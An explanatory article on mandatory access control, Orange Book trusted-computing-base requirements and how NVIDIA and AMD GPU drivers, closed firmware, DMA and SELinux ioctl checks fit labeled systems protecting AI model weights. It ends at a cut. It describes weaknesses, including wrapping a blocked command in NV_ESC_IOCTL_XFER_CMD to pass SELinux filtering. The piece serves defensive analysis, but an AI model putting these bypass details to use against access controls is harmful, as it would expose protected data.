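# Proprietary GPU drivers in the trusted computing base of labeled operating systems

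## What did labeled operating systems require of their kernels?

A labeled operating system attaches a sensitivity label to every process and every file. Its kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices, compares the two labels before it lets a process access a file. Users cannot change labels at will, and a file's owner cannot waive the comparison. Security engineers call this mandatory access control, as opposed to discretionary access control, where owners set permissions on their own files. The early designs served military users. Linux now provides the same kind of control through its SELinux component.

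GPUs (graphics processing units) train and run most large AI models. A machine with a GPU needs the maker's driver, which includes kernel code, firmware that runs on the GPU and libraries that ordinary programs call. Outsiders cannot inspect some of this code. The GPU also reads and writes the machine's main memory on its own. This conflicts with the aims of labeled systems, whose designers wanted a kernel small enough for evaluators to examine in full. The extent of the conflict depends on the designers' exact requirements for the kernel, which they wrote down between 1972 and 1985.

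### One computer, several clearances

In the early 1970s the US Air Force mostly ran computers on which every user was cleared for the most secret item in the machine. This removed the insider problem by definition, but it required separate computers and extra clearances. A panel that worked on a research plan for the Air Force thought that trustworthy shared machines might save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running systems with classified data (Anderson 1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*).

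The Anderson panel was concerned about users with valid accounts who write hostile programs. Commercial systems of the day could not withstand them. Every known "tiger team", a group of experts hired to try to break into a system, had succeeded. Anderson added that if a team failed, the owner still would not know whether the system was secure. The same is true of bug hunting in drivers today. The panel wanted a design that people could analyze.

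### Labels and the two rules

A label consists of a level from an ordered scale and a set of unordered categories. On a typical scale, Secret ranks below Top Secret. The categories mark topics or projects.

An AI company might use two levels, Internal and the higher Restricted, and two categories, Weights and Bio. Weights covers anything that holds a model's parameters, and Bio covers material from tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Each label has one level and either, both or neither of the categories, so there are eight possible labels. If the company saved a checkpoint, a file with a model's parameters at some point in training, it would label it ⟨Restricted, {Weights}⟩.

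The pair notation follows the lecture slides of Bellovin (2005), who also gives the rule for comparing labels. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

⟨L₁, C₁⟩ dominates ⟨L₂, C₂⟩ if and only if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

Some pairs of labels are incomparable. For example, ⟨Restricted, {Bio}⟩ has a higher level than ⟨Internal, {Weights}⟩ but lacks the category Weights, so neither dominates the other.

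Two access rules rest on this comparison. The version that American evaluators used is in the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which most people call the Orange Book. A process may read a file only if the process's label dominates the file's (no reading up). A process may write a file only if the file's label dominates the process's (no writing down). For the checkpoint they work out as follows:

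| Process | Its label | Read the checkpoint? | Write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | ⟨Restricted, {Weights}⟩ | Yes | Yes |
| Biology evaluation of the model | ⟨Restricted, {Weights, Bio}⟩ | Yes | No |
| Biology data pipeline | ⟨Restricted, {Bio}⟩ | No | No |
| Progress dashboard | ⟨Internal, {Weights}⟩ | No | Yes |

The dashboard has a lower label than the checkpoint, so it may write to the checkpoint but not read it. Under these rules alone, it could overwrite the checkpoint with bad data. The rules protect secrecy, while integrity depends on other controls, chiefly the ordinary permissions set by the file's owner, which a labeled system also checks.

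The rule against writing down exists because of Trojan horses, useful programs with a hidden function that abuses the rights of whoever runs them. Suppose a researcher with access to the checkpoint runs a file converter that a stranger wrote. The converter has all the researcher's rights, so owner-set permissions do not stop it from copying the checkpoint into a file that the whole company can read. The label prevents this because the converter's process runs at ⟨Restricted, {Weights}⟩ whatever its code does, and the kernel blocks it from writing to an Internal file.

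The two rules together also control longer chains of copying. If a process reads file A and writes file B, the process's label dominates A's and B's label dominates the process's, so B's label dominates A's. However many times data is copied, it can end up only under labels that dominate its original one. For the checkpoint, only two of the eight labels qualify, its own and ⟨Restricted, {Weights, Bio}⟩. To publish the model, the company has to lower the label with a program that the system exempts from the second rule. The formal literature calls a process running such a program a trusted subject.

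Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the mathematical treatment of such rules at the MITRE Corporation. A later form of their model includes a theorem that if a system starts in a secure state and changes only by operations that obey the rules, every later state is also secure. McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, argued that the model is inadequate, and that no adequate definition of a secure system can rest on secure states alone. On a machine with a GPU, a simpler limit is that the theorem covers only the reads and writes that the kernel checks, not copies that travel by another route.

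### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel gave the name "reference monitor" to the idea of a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, another program or a device. The mechanism compares each reference with a list of what the program's user may do. The panel set three requirements for any implementation.

The mechanism must be tamperproof, since anyone who can alter it can switch off the policy. The system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured", because otherwise nobody has grounds to believe that it works correctly in all cases.

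The check must always be invoked. If designers suspend it for some programs, perhaps because those programs need speed or wide access to memory, then according to Anderson those programs count as part of the security apparatus. They too must be tamperproof and small enough to analyze, so evaluators have more to examine.

The panel applied its requirements to GCOS III, an operating system running on the Honeywell HIS 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but programs had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check suspended. If the supervisor is counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which the panel considered far too many to analyze completely. Several penetration exercises against the supervisor had already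 succeeded. A GPU driver inside a modern kernel is in much the same position, because programs call it for a service they cannot perform themselves, and it does the work with more privilege than they have.

### The trusted computing base

By 1985 the Department of Defense wanted criteria that would also fit commercial systems too large or complex to meet the size requirement. It used a broader term, the trusted computing base (TCB), for all the protection mechanisms in a computer, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce the security policy. Designers must draw the TCB's boundary so that protection doesn't depend on anything outside it. A component is therefore part of the TCB if its failure could break the policy. "Trusted" here means that the policy depends on the component, even if the component is unreliable. The Department warned that the TCB of a general-purpose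 system may include the whole operating system, and that confidence falls as the amount of code grows.

The criteria sort systems into classes, from D at the bottom through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. B1 is the lowest class that requires labels, and it also requires a team of evaluators to analyze the design documents, source code and object code of the TCB. The developer doesn't have to publish any of this material, so a vendor could in principle show closed code to evaluators in confidence. But a TCB cannot meet the requirement if it includes code that the evaluators cannot obtain.

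B2 adds requirements for the TCB's structure. The developer must divide the TCB into well-defined and largely independent modules, design each one for least privilege, and use the hardware to separate the parts that are critical to protection from the rest. Evaluators also expect a formal model of the policy and a thorough search for covert storage channels, in which one process leaks data to another through a shared resource such as disk space. The developer needs tools to build a new version of the TCB from source and compare it with the old one, so that only the intended changes go in.

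At B3 the developer has to make the TCB small. The Department of Defense asked for "significant system engineering" to minimize complexity and exclude every module not critical to protection, but it set no limit in lines of code. Testing must reveal no design flaws in a B3 system and no more than a few correctable implementation flaws.

Scheduling matrix multiplications has nothing to do with enforcing labels, so the developer of a B3 system should keep a GPU driver out of the TCB. But a driver that runs with kernel privileges can break the security policy when it fails, which makes it part of the TCB by definition. The only way to meet both requirements is to remove the driver's kernel privileges, as Honeywell did when it let drivers run outside the kernel on SCOMP, a system that reached A1.

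A1 adds no new features but requires far more analysis. The developer writes a formal specification of the TCB, shows that it agrees with the policy model, using formal techniques where tools exist, and maps it to the source code. The specification must include hardware and firmware if their properties are visible at the TCB's interface. For mechanisms that are internal to the TCB and left out of the specification, the Department of Defense asked only for a clear description, and it gave direct memory access as an example. Even the strictest class therefore required no proof for devices that access memory directly. A1 also requires trusted distribution, meaning procedures to ensure that the software, firmware and hardware updates a customer receives match the master copies exactly.

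Devices also carry labels, and from B1 upward the TCB treats each device as single-level or multilevel. A single-level device handles data of one label at a time and doesn't have to be trusted to keep labels apart. A GPU that runs jobs for two labels at once is a multilevel device by this definition, and keeping their data separate depends on the GPU.

Another rule, which the Department of Defense called object reuse, starts lower, at C2, and applies in every class above it. Before the system gives a piece of storage to a new process, it must revoke all earlier rights to the contents, and the new process must not be able to obtain anything the previous user left there, even in encrypted form. The Department listed page frames of memory, disk sectors and magnetic tape as examples of such storage. If the training job ends and the kernel gives the job's memory to the dashboard without clearing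 it, the dashboard can read the checkpoint's parameters without opening the file, so the kernel never compares labels.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, compared data left in storage to an unerased blackboard and described an attack on GCOS III that recovered user names and passwords from buffers the system had failed to clear. The simple countermeasure is to clear storage after every use. Anderson explained that systems left this out because it takes time, and most users did not want the delay.

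### Kernel modules, DMA and the IOMMU

A kernel module is code that an administrator loads into a running kernel, usually to support a device. Processors run ordinary programs in an unprivileged mode and the kernel in a privileged one. A module runs in the privileged mode and shares the kernel's memory, so nothing isolates it from the code that compares labels. A faulty or hostile module can overwrite that code, change the label on a process, or read the checkpoint from memory while another program has it open. Anderson described the same problem in what he called monolithic, totally privileged executives, where every part has to be correct because every part can access everything. He considered even systems of around 100,000 instructions practically impossible to validate on those terms.

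Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write main memory without the processor carrying out each transfer. The driver tells the device where a buffer lies and how long it is, and the device moves the data while the processor does other work. Training moves so much data that a GPU would hardly be useful without DMA. Ordinary programs reach memory through page tables, which the kernel sets up and the processor consults on each access. The kernel uses these tables to keep one process out of another's memory. Miller, Henderson and Jelinek tell Linux driver writers in *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide* that DMA does not go through these page tables. A device using a wrong or malicious address can therefore read memory that no process with the same label could reach.

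Concern about attacks through device I/O is as old as the reference monitor. Anderson credited Major Roger Schell of the Air Force with identifying an attack in which a program starts a repeated output operation on memory it shares with the operating system, then calls a system function that puts sensitive data there. The device copies the data out before the system can erase it. In a second version, the device writes to memory instead of reading it, and replaces an address the system has saved so that control returns to the attacker's code in privileged mode.

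An IOMMU is hardware that translates the addresses a device uses into physical memory addresses, much as page tables do for programs. In Linux, the driver asks the kernel to map a buffer for the device, and the kernel sets up an entry and returns an address for the device to use. The driver should remove the mapping after the transfer. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page describes such hardware, including Intel's VT-d and AMD's AMD-Vi, as helping to keep devices within their assigned boundaries. Miller and colleagues note that some simple systems have no IOMMU, and there the device uses physical addresses directly. An IOMMU's entries hold addresses but no sensitivity labels, so if the driver maps the wrong buffer, the IOMMU allows the transfer. The IOMMU also restrains only the device, so a driver inside the kernel can still reach the same memory through the processor.

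### Five cases

Labels may work well against one kind of problem and fail completely against another, so a single verdict on a GPU machine would mean little. Five cases cover the range of problems, and the checkpoint is at risk in each.

1. An honest user makes a mistake. A researcher tries to copy the checkpoint into a folder labeled Internal. Nobody is attacking anything, and the kernel only has to refuse the write.

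2. A malicious program uses only permitted interfaces. This is the Trojan horse converter, which reads what its user may read and calls the GPU driver as any program may. It exploits no flaw. The danger lies in any permitted path that carries data from one label to another without a check.

3. A program exploits a flaw in the driver. In a system that Anderson described, one routine copied data between user and system memory without checking the addresses properly, and users could overwrite parts of the operating system with it. GPU drivers take requests through a similar door, the ioctl, a system call that carries device-specific commands.

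4. The GPU or its firmware is compromised. The attacker's code now runs on the device and issues its own DMA requests, even if every line of the kernel and the driver is correct.

5. The vendor is malicious, or someone has subverted it. Anderson saw no way to certify that an operating system was free of trap doors, hidden mechanisms for getting round its protection, when the manufacturer maintained the software. He also foresaw rigged updates that look legitimate to the operators who install them. Trusted distribution at A1 catches a package that somebody altered on the way to the customer. It does nothing if the master copy already contains the trap door.

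## What does a GPU training node load into its kernel, and how much of it is closed?

NVIDIA now publishes the source of its Linux driver's kernel modules but keeps the firmware and nearly all of the libraries closed, so people call the driver open source or proprietary depending on which part they mean. The parts also differ in what they can do on a labeled system, because some run inside the kernel and others run with no more rights than the user who started them.

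| Component | Where it runs | Privilege | Does NVIDIA publish the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main module (nvidia.ko) | Host kernel | Full kernel privilege | Yes, for the open version |
| Unified-memory module (nvidia-uvm.ko) | Host kernel | Full kernel privilege | Yes |
| Display modules (nvidia-modeset.ko, nvidia-drm.ko) | Host kernel | Full kernel privilege | Yes, for the open version |
| Network peer-memory module (nvidia-peermem.ko) | Host kernel | Full kernel privilege | Yes |
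| Storage module (nvidia-fs.ko), optional | Host kernel | Full kernel privilege | Yes |
| GSP firmware | A controller on the GPU | Manages a device that has DMA | No |
| CUDA libraries | Inside each user's program | The program's own rights and label | Almost none |
| Fabric Manager, optional | A service on the host | Usually administrator | No |

### The kernel modules

NVIDIA lists five kernel modules in the documentation for its 595-series driver. Four of them depend on the main one, nvidia.ko, which starts the GPU, allocates its memory, handles its interrupts and receives ioctl calls from programs.

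The unified-memory module lets a program use the same addresses for its data whether the data is in main memory or on the GPU. If the GPU accesses a page in main memory, the module moves the page to the GPU or maps it so that the GPU can reach it, which requires working closely with the kernel's memory manager. An extension called heterogeneous memory management covers memory that a program allocated without going through the GPU driver.

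Two modules handle displays, though a training node normally has no screen. One sets display modes such as resolution, and the other connects the driver to Linux's standard graphics interface. NVIDIA's *Driver Installation Guide* offers a compute-only installation for servers that leaves out the desktop libraries, but on Red Hat systems the compute-only and desktop-only commands install the same package of kernel modules. An administrator who wants the display code out of the kernel has to block those two modules separately. Under the B3 standard, developers exclude code that isn't needed for protection, and the display modules would be the easiest such code on the machine to remove.

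Training across many servers adds more components. The peer-memory module lets a network adapter read and write GPU memory directly, so GPUs in different machines can exchange results without going through main memory. The GPUDirect Storage module, nvidia-fs, lets data move directly between disks and GPU memory. Administrators install it separately, as they do Fabric Manager, which runs outside the kernel and sets up the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs inside a large server.

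The published source of the five main modules comes to something on the order of a million lines, and a good part of that is machine-generated headers. Sizes in memory give another measure. In a Red Hat bug report, Murrell (2022), in *SELinux is preventing gst-plugin-scan from 'getattr' accesses*, listed the modules loaded on a Fedora laptop with a Quadro RTX 3000 GPU:

| Module | Loaded size in November 2022 (bytes) |
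|---|---|
| nvidia | 55,250,944 |
| nvidia_uvm | 2,859,008 |
| nvidia_modeset | 1,187,840 |
| nvidia_drm | 73,728 |

The total is about 59 megabytes, and the main module accounts for 93 percent of it. These are historical figures from a laptop, so a current training node will differ, but they allow a rough comparison with GCOS III, whose supervisor and supporting software the Anderson panel judged far too large to analyze. Each instruction on that Honeywell machine took up one 36-bit word, so 300,000 instructions came to about 1.35 megabytes. The laptop's main GPU module was about 40 times as large. Loaded size includes data as well as instructions, so the ratio overstates the difference in code, but hardly by enough to make the module small enough to analyze by the panel's standard.

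### From closed modules to open ones

For most of the driver's history, NVIDIA shipped only proprietary kernel modules. In May 2022 it released open ones with its R515 driver, under a choice of the MIT or GPLv2 license. According to *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024), the first release was meant for data-center GPUs, and support for GeForce and workstation cards was still in alpha. Owners of those cards had to set a module option to use the open modules. NVIDIA had already announced that the open modules would eventually replace the closed ones.

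Starting with the R560 series in 2024, NVIDIA's installers chose the open modules by default wherever the hardware allowed. In *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, an NVIDIA representative explained that the company had been testing three arrangements: closed modules, closed modules with work moved to the GSP, and open modules. Running every test plan on all three was expensive, so NVIDIA preferred to concentrate on the open modules and steer users to the arrangement it tested most.

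Which modules a node can use depends on the generation of its GPUs:

| GPU generation | Modules that work |
|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta (such as the V100) | Proprietary only |
| Turing, Ampere (A100), Ada, Hopper (H100) | Either |
| Grace Hopper, Blackwell (B200) and later | Open only |

NVIDIA is ending driver support for the three generations in the first row. According to its *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule*, the 580 series is the last to support them. Every GPU that later series support can therefore run the open modules, although in 2024 NVIDIA recommended them for GPU virtualization only from Ada onward. Owners of older cards may get an alternative from outside NVIDIA. Ferreira (2026), in *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*, reported on a new Rust driver that runs on the V100.

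NVIDIA's newest driver series, R620, began on November 4, 2026 with version 620.70.06, according to Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 620.70.06 Kicks Off New R620 Linux Driver Series* (2026). By the end of the month, NVIDIA's developer forum listed 620.73.04 as the current production release. NVIDIA's installation guides have been dropping the proprietary modules. In December 2025, the guide to the 590 series still had a section on installing them (NVIDIA, 2025). The current data-center page, NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules*, gives commands only for the open modules and describes all five as open source.

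Some features also work only with the open modules, including GPUDirect Storage, heterogeneous memory management and confidential computing, which aims to protect data on the GPU from the host. A new training cluster will almost certainly run the open modules. This lets outsiders read the modules' code, but whether it changes security in other ways is a separate question.

### What the published source covers

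The proprietary and open modules come from the same underlying code. The SourceForge project description for *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module* divides that code into two layers. The kernel interface layer connects the driver to a particular Linux kernel, and whoever installs the driver has to build this layer with the same tools used to build the kernel. The larger layer doesn't depend on the operating system, so NVIDIA can compile it once for everyone.

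NVIDIA processes the shared code before publishing it, so the published files are not exactly the ones its engineers work on. Even for the open modules, the standard installation package contains the second layer as a compiled binary. A security team that reads the source and then runs the standard installer is trusting NVIDIA that the binary matches the source.

The team can avoid this by building the modules itself. It removes any existing driver, uses NVIDIA's package to install everything except the kernel modules, and then compiles the published source of the same release. This partly meets the B2 requirement for tools that rebuild the TCB from source and compare versions. The team can compare the source of two releases line by line, and it knows that it built its modules from the source it read.

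It can't do the same for the rest of the driver. NVIDIA's instructions, which Debian packages with the modules, require GSP firmware and user-space components from the matching release. Debian's move from version 535.247.01 to 535.261.03 therefore required new firmware as well as new modules. An administrator who wants a fix to the open part must also accept any changes in the closed parts.

### The firmware

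The GPU System Processor (GSP) is a controller on the GPU. NVIDIA introduced it with the Turing generation, and the open modules depend on it, so they do not run on older cards. At startup the kernel module loads a firmware file onto the GPU. The GSP then does much of the work of starting and managing the hardware, and the module sends it requests and receives answers through message queues in main memory. The firmware file is tens of megabytes, similar in size to the main kernel module of 2022.

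Before the GSP, the host driver did this work. On GPU generations that support both the open and proprietary modules, the proprietary ones can still do it with the GSP firmware turned off. The drawbacks NVIDIA lists for the open modules give some idea of what moved to the GSP. The GPU starts more slowly, and leaving a power-saving mode can take longer because the driver has to restore the GSP's state.

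NVIDIA opened the kernel side of its driver only for GPUs where closed firmware on an onboard processor, the GSP, does part of the driver's work. The change still matters because code in the host kernel can overwrite the labels directly, while code on the GSP has to get past any IOMMU first. H100 owners can choose between closed code in the kernel and a larger amount of closed code on the GPU, but Blackwell GPUs work only with the open kernel modules.

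The firmware still belongs in the TCB, because it manages the GPU, which holds the checkpoint's parameters during training and can read and write main memory. Publishing the modules therefore doesn't meet even the B1 requirement for source code. Unless NVIDIA showed evaluators the firmware's source in confidence, they could read the code that sends requests to the GSP but would have to trust the firmware that handles them.

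### The libraries

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running general computation on GPUs. Its driver library, libcuda, turns a program's requests into GPU commands and ioctl calls. Other libraries supply fast matrix multiplication and standard neural-network operations. Together, these libraries can take up more than a gigabyte, far more than the kernel modules and firmware combined. NVIDIA's user-space components are the same whichever kernel modules are installed, and in 2024 the company's representative knew of no plans to publish more of their source.

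So by size, most of the vendor driver is closed, but these libraries are the least worrying closed part for a labeled system. They run in the processor's unprivileged mode, inside the user's own process and under its label. A Trojan horse hidden in the matrix library could read the checkpoint whenever the training job did, but it could not write to an Internal file. The libraries stay outside the TCB as long as the kernel confines the process to what its label allows.

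The CUDA libraries would become part of the trusted computing base if the company wrote a release program that tests a checkpoint on the GPU before lowering its label. That program would be a trusted subject, and every library it loaded would share its exemption from the rule against writing down. The company would do better to run the GPU test in an ordinary labeled process and keep the program that changes the label small and free of CUDA.

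A cautious site also cannot replace the modules while keeping the libraries. Linux already includes Nouveau, an open driver that volunteers started for NVIDIA hardware, but in 2024 NVIDIA's closed libraries, including CUDA, could not run on it. NVIDIA also doesn't intend to submit its own open modules to the main Linux kernel, so someone has to install and maintain them separately.

### AMD's arrangement

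AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in data-center GPUs, divides its driver differently. Its kernel driver, amdgpu, is part of the Linux kernel source, where other kernel developers can review changes and distributors compile it with the rest of the kernel. AMD also offers a newer copy that data centers can install separately. Most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is open source too. But amdgpu loads closed firmware for several controllers on the GPU, including those that schedule work and manage power. The driver is also several million lines long, though most of those lines are automatically generated definitions of hardware registers. A buyer who switches from NVIDIA to AMD gets readable libraries and a driver in the kernel source, but still has closed firmware on a device with DMA and a kernel driver much too large for the kind of complete analysis that Anderson wanted.

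### Taint and module signatures

Linux's taint flags record that certain kinds of modules have been loaded, but they do not keep those modules away from the labels. Kernel developers introduced taint because they could not debug crashes that involved code they could not read. When an administrator loads a module that declares a proprietary license, the kernel sets a flag that stays on until the next restart, even if the administrator unloads the module. Other flags mark modules from outside the kernel's own source and modules without a valid signature.

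A module declares its license in a line of text, which the command modinfo displays. The line reads "NVIDIA" in NVIDIA's proprietary main module and "Dual MIT/GPL" in the open one. The open module therefore avoids the proprietary flag but still sets the one for outside code. The declared license also affects which kernel functions a module may call, since developers reserve some for modules with a GPL-compatible license. None of this limits what a running module can do to memory. A tainted kernel enforces labels as before unless the module interferes.

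Administrators can configure the kernel to refuse modules that lack a valid signature. A module's builder signs it with a private key, and the kernel checks the signature against the public keys it holds. The major distributions usually turn on this requirement when the machine uses Secure Boot, a firmware feature that starts only signed boot software.

NVIDIA's modules fit awkwardly into this scheme because many sites compile them on the machine where they will run, so the distributor can't sign them in advance. A module has to match its kernel, so each kernel update triggers an automatic rebuild unless the site uses precompiled modules. Sites that compile their own usually create a signing key and enroll the public half as a "machine owner key", which the kernel then accepts. If the private half stays on the training node so that rebuilds can run unattended, an intruder with administrator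 rights can use it to sign a hostile module. It is safer to build and sign the modules on a separate machine and copy them to the nodes.

NVIDIA also signs its installation packages. As with trusted distribution at A1, a module with an exploitable flaw or a trap door still passes either signature check if the right key signed it. Signing helps mainly with the third and fourth of the five cases, because it makes it harder for an attacker who has gained administrator rights to load their own module and take over the kernel.

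### Third-party modules in certified systems

The Common Criteria, an international scheme, has replaced the Orange Book that governments once used to rate systems. A laboratory evaluates a product against a document called a security target, which identifies the product and version, lists its security functions and describes the configuration tested. A certificate for a Linux distribution applies to the distribution in that configuration.

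The evaluated configuration of a certified operating system normally excludes GPU modules from outside the distribution. Loading one puts code the laboratory hasn't seen into the kernel, where it can change the behavior of every function the laboratory examined. The certificate remains valid for the product as its maker submitted it, but it doesn't cover the GPU node, which is now a different system. Publishing the module's source doesn't change this, because the certificate covers only what the laboratory evaluated. AMD's driver is more likely to be covered because it ships in the distributor's kernel, but security targets also list the hardware they cover, and a GPU server may not be included.

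NVIDIA's guide to the 590 driver series lists "validated" Linux configurations, which pair each distribution with particular kernel and compiler versions. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6, for example, is paired with kernel 5.14.0-570.12.1. "Validated" means that NVIDIA's quality-assurance staff tested that the driver works on these configurations, not that anyone evaluated whether they enforce labels correctly.

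A sponsor could ask a laboratory to include the GPU modules and firmware in the evaluation. The laboratory would need NVIDIA's cooperation for the firmware, and the result would apply to only one driver release. The two 535-series releases that Debian packaged in 2025 were less than three months apart, and R620 had a second release within its first month. An operator would soon have to either keep the evaluated version and go without later security fixes, or install the fixes and run a system that no longer matches its certificate. Each update would also bring new closed firmware.

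## How do labels apply to GPU devices, and do operators keep them on?

A Linux program reaches a GPU through device files in the /dev directory, which lead to a driver instead of stored data. SELinux labels these files like any others, so it can deny a program all access to the GPU. It has much less control over what the program does once it has access. Some administrators have turned SELinux's checks off, for one container or a whole machine, because GPU software failed with them on.

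### What SELinux checks when a program uses a GPU

An SELinux label contains a level, categories and a type, which identifies the kind of process or file. The policy lists what each type of process may do to each type of file, and SELinux refuses everything else. A container is a group of processes that sees only its own part of the file system but shares the host's kernel. These processes usually have the type container_t.

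gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for a sandbox that runs Linux programs, names the device files that a CUDA program needs. They are /dev/nvidiactl for general control of the driver, a numbered file for each GPU starting with /dev/nvidia0, and /dev/nvidia-uvm for unified memory. A program uses these files in three steps:

1. It opens the file. The kernel applies the ordinary file permissions, and then SELinux checks whether the process's type may open, read and write files of the device's type. It also compares levels and categories.

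2. It sends ioctl calls. SELinux checks the ioctl permission on every call before the driver receives it. The kernel then hands the command to the driver's handler, which, as *The Linux IOCTL Census* (2026) explains, processes the caller's data with kernel privileges.

3. It maps memory. The program tells the driver in an ioctl which memory it wants, then calls mmap to make that memory appear among its own addresses. SELinux checks the map permission on the device file, but it doesn't know which memory the driver will attach.

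After the third step, the program reads and writes the mapped memory with ordinary processor instructions, which SELinux does not check. According to gVisor, programs generally move data this way and use ioctls for control, so most data moves after the last SELinux check.

Kernel logs show what the labels look like. Red Hat's *selinux AVC when using pcp-pmda-nvidia-gpu*, a bug report, includes entries from December 2025 for a program that collects GPU statistics:

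| Process or file | SELinux label |
|---|---|
| Monitoring program | system_u:system_r:pcp_pmcd_t:s0 |
| /dev/nvidia0 | unconfined_u:object_r:xserver_misc_device_t:s0 |
| /dev/nvidiactl | system_u:object_r:device_t:s0 |

The third field is the type and the last is the level. No rule let the monitoring program's type use either device, so SELinux logged denials for open, read, write and ioctl operations. SELinux was in permissive mode for this program, meaning it logged violations without blocking them, and the program ran normally.

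### Categories keep files apart, but not GPU users

Both GPU files in the log have the level s0 and no categories. On ordinary files, categories separate one container from another. For example, openSUSE's *container_selinux* manual describes two containers running as container_t, one with the categories c1 and c2 and the other with c3 and c4. The first container can write to files that have its own categories or none, but not to the second container's files. The tool that starts the containers chooses their categories. Choosing two out of SELinux's usual 1,024 categories gives 523,776 pairs, which is enough for any one machine.

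SELinux's category rules for containers are weaker than the rules for military systems. They let a container with categories write down to a file that has none, if the file's type allows it. Sites that want to prevent this need SELinux's separate multilevel policy.

Since the GPU files have no categories, any container whose type has GPU access can use them. Suppose the training job and the biology data pipeline run in two containers on one node. Their categories stop the pipeline from reading the checkpoint file, but both containers may open /dev/nvidia0. A container's setup determines which GPUs it can use. The container software places certain device files inside the container and, according to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* page, configures cgroups, a separate Linux mechanism that can restrict devices. If the two containers share a GPU, the driver has to isolate them from each other. According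 to gVisor, the driver by default stops a program from using GPU objects that another program created through its own open control file.

Under a multilevel policy, the company could label one GPU ⟨Restricted, {Weights}⟩ and another ⟨Restricted, {Bio}⟩, which would make them single-level devices in the Orange Book's terms. A program that opens a device file for both reading and writing must have the same label as the file, because the two labels have to dominate each other. But jobs on either GPU also need /dev/nvidiactl and /dev/nvidia-uvm. The administrator would have to exempt these shared files from the rules or create a second set with a different label. Linux permits a second set because labels belong to files and one device can have several files. Either way, both jobs send their requests to the same driver code in the same kernel.

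### How fine the ioctl check can be

SELinux originally had a single ioctl permission for each device type. Vander Stoep (2015), in *Ioctl Command Whitelisting in SELinux*, objected that this permission granted all or none of the hundreds of capabilities that one open file can give a program. Vander Stoep wrote a kernel change that lets a policy list the permitted commands by number. According to the change's description, the same driver may offer harmless commands, such as reading its version, and dangerous ones, such as writing to physical memory. If a policy has no such list, SELinux still checks only the general permission.

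An ioctl command is a 32-bit number that encodes the direction and size of the transfer, an 8-bit type and an 8-bit command number. SELinux filters on the type and command number. In Red Hat's log, the monitoring program sent 0xc04846d2 and SELinux recorded 0x46d2. NVIDIA's main module uses the type 0x46, so a policy could distinguish at most 256 commands to that module.

Command numbers don't distinguish all of the driver's operations, because one command can perform many of them. gVisor's engineers traced a minimal CUDA program and listed 14 commands sent to the main module, one of which, NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL, they called "essentially another level of ioctls". The program puts a second number in the command's data, and the driver uses it to choose the operation. NVIDIA's headers define hundreds of these operations, and the set changes between driver releases. A partial list on pkg.go.dev,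 an index of Go software, includes operations that read a GPU's position on the PCI bus, report its virtualization mode, and attach GPUs or memory to a shared object. Debian's *nv_escape.h* gives the outer command the number 0x2A, so SELinux checks all of these operations as the same command, 0x462a.

CUDA uses two other commands that also cover several operations each. One creates GPU objects of whatever class the program names in the command's data, and the other manages GPU memory according to a function number.

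Another command, NV_ESC_IOCTL_XFER_CMD, defeats filtering by command number more directly. In Debian's *nv.c*, from version 555.58.02 of the open modules, the driver reads a new command number from the caller's data and proceeds as if the program had sent that one. If a policy blocks a dangerous command but permits this transfer command, a program can get past the filter by wrapping the blocked command in the permitted one.

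NVIDIA's driver itself checks the operations inside NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL. In source code that NVIDIA published in 2023, the driver looks up the access rights for each operation and allows only the kernel to use some calling methods. But these checks do not compare sensitivity labels. SELinux can allow or deny a program access to CUDA, but it can't limit the program to only some of these operations.

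gVisor gets around this by placing its own code between the program and the driver. That code copies each request, reads the inner number, and forwards only the operations its developers have implemented. Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, could not do this, because it cannot read parameters that a program passes through memory. The engineers could not tell how many known driver flaws such filtering would block, since NVIDIA's security notices gave too little detail.

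### Filtering GPU commands on Android

Android phones show what number-based filtering can do with a more suitable driver. In Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025), published on December 9, the company described how it worked with Arm to filter commands to the Mali GPU driver, which about 45 percent of Android devices use. They sorted the commands into three groups:

- Ordinary apps may use the commands they need for normal operation.
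- Only a debugging shell and apps marked as debuggable may use the profiling commands.
- The policy blocks obsolete commands and those meant for developing the GPU driver.

Google introduced the GPU syscall filter gradually to avoid breaking apps. It first applied the filter to selected system apps and logged the calls that would have been blocked. It later made the restrictions the default for all apps and let developers request exceptions. According to the Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering* page, Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 phones use the filter, and phone makers can adopt it from Android 16 QPR2 onward. The filter applies only to apps built for a chosen Android version or later, so older apps can keep access to the commands it would block.

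The filter stops apps from exploiting flaws in the commands it blocks, including undiscovered flaws, but not flaws in the commands it permits. It does not separate data by sensitivity, since every ordinary app gets the same commands.

Arm publishes an official classification of Mali's commands and plans to maintain it in future releases. A comparable list for NVIDIA would have to classify the operations inside NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL, and something other than SELinux would have to enforce that list. In the meantime, a data center could test which of the outer commands its jobs need and block the rest. The *IOCTL Census* provides a searchable record of commands and permission checks for 878 Linux modules, but it is compiled from the kernel's own source, which doesn't include NVIDIA's.

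### Where operators have relaxed the checks

Public information about operators' settings comes mostly from manuals, bug trackers and support forums. People write to bug trackers and forums when something breaks, so these records document problems and workarounds but don't show how common they are. The records also don't cover the settings at frontier AI developers.

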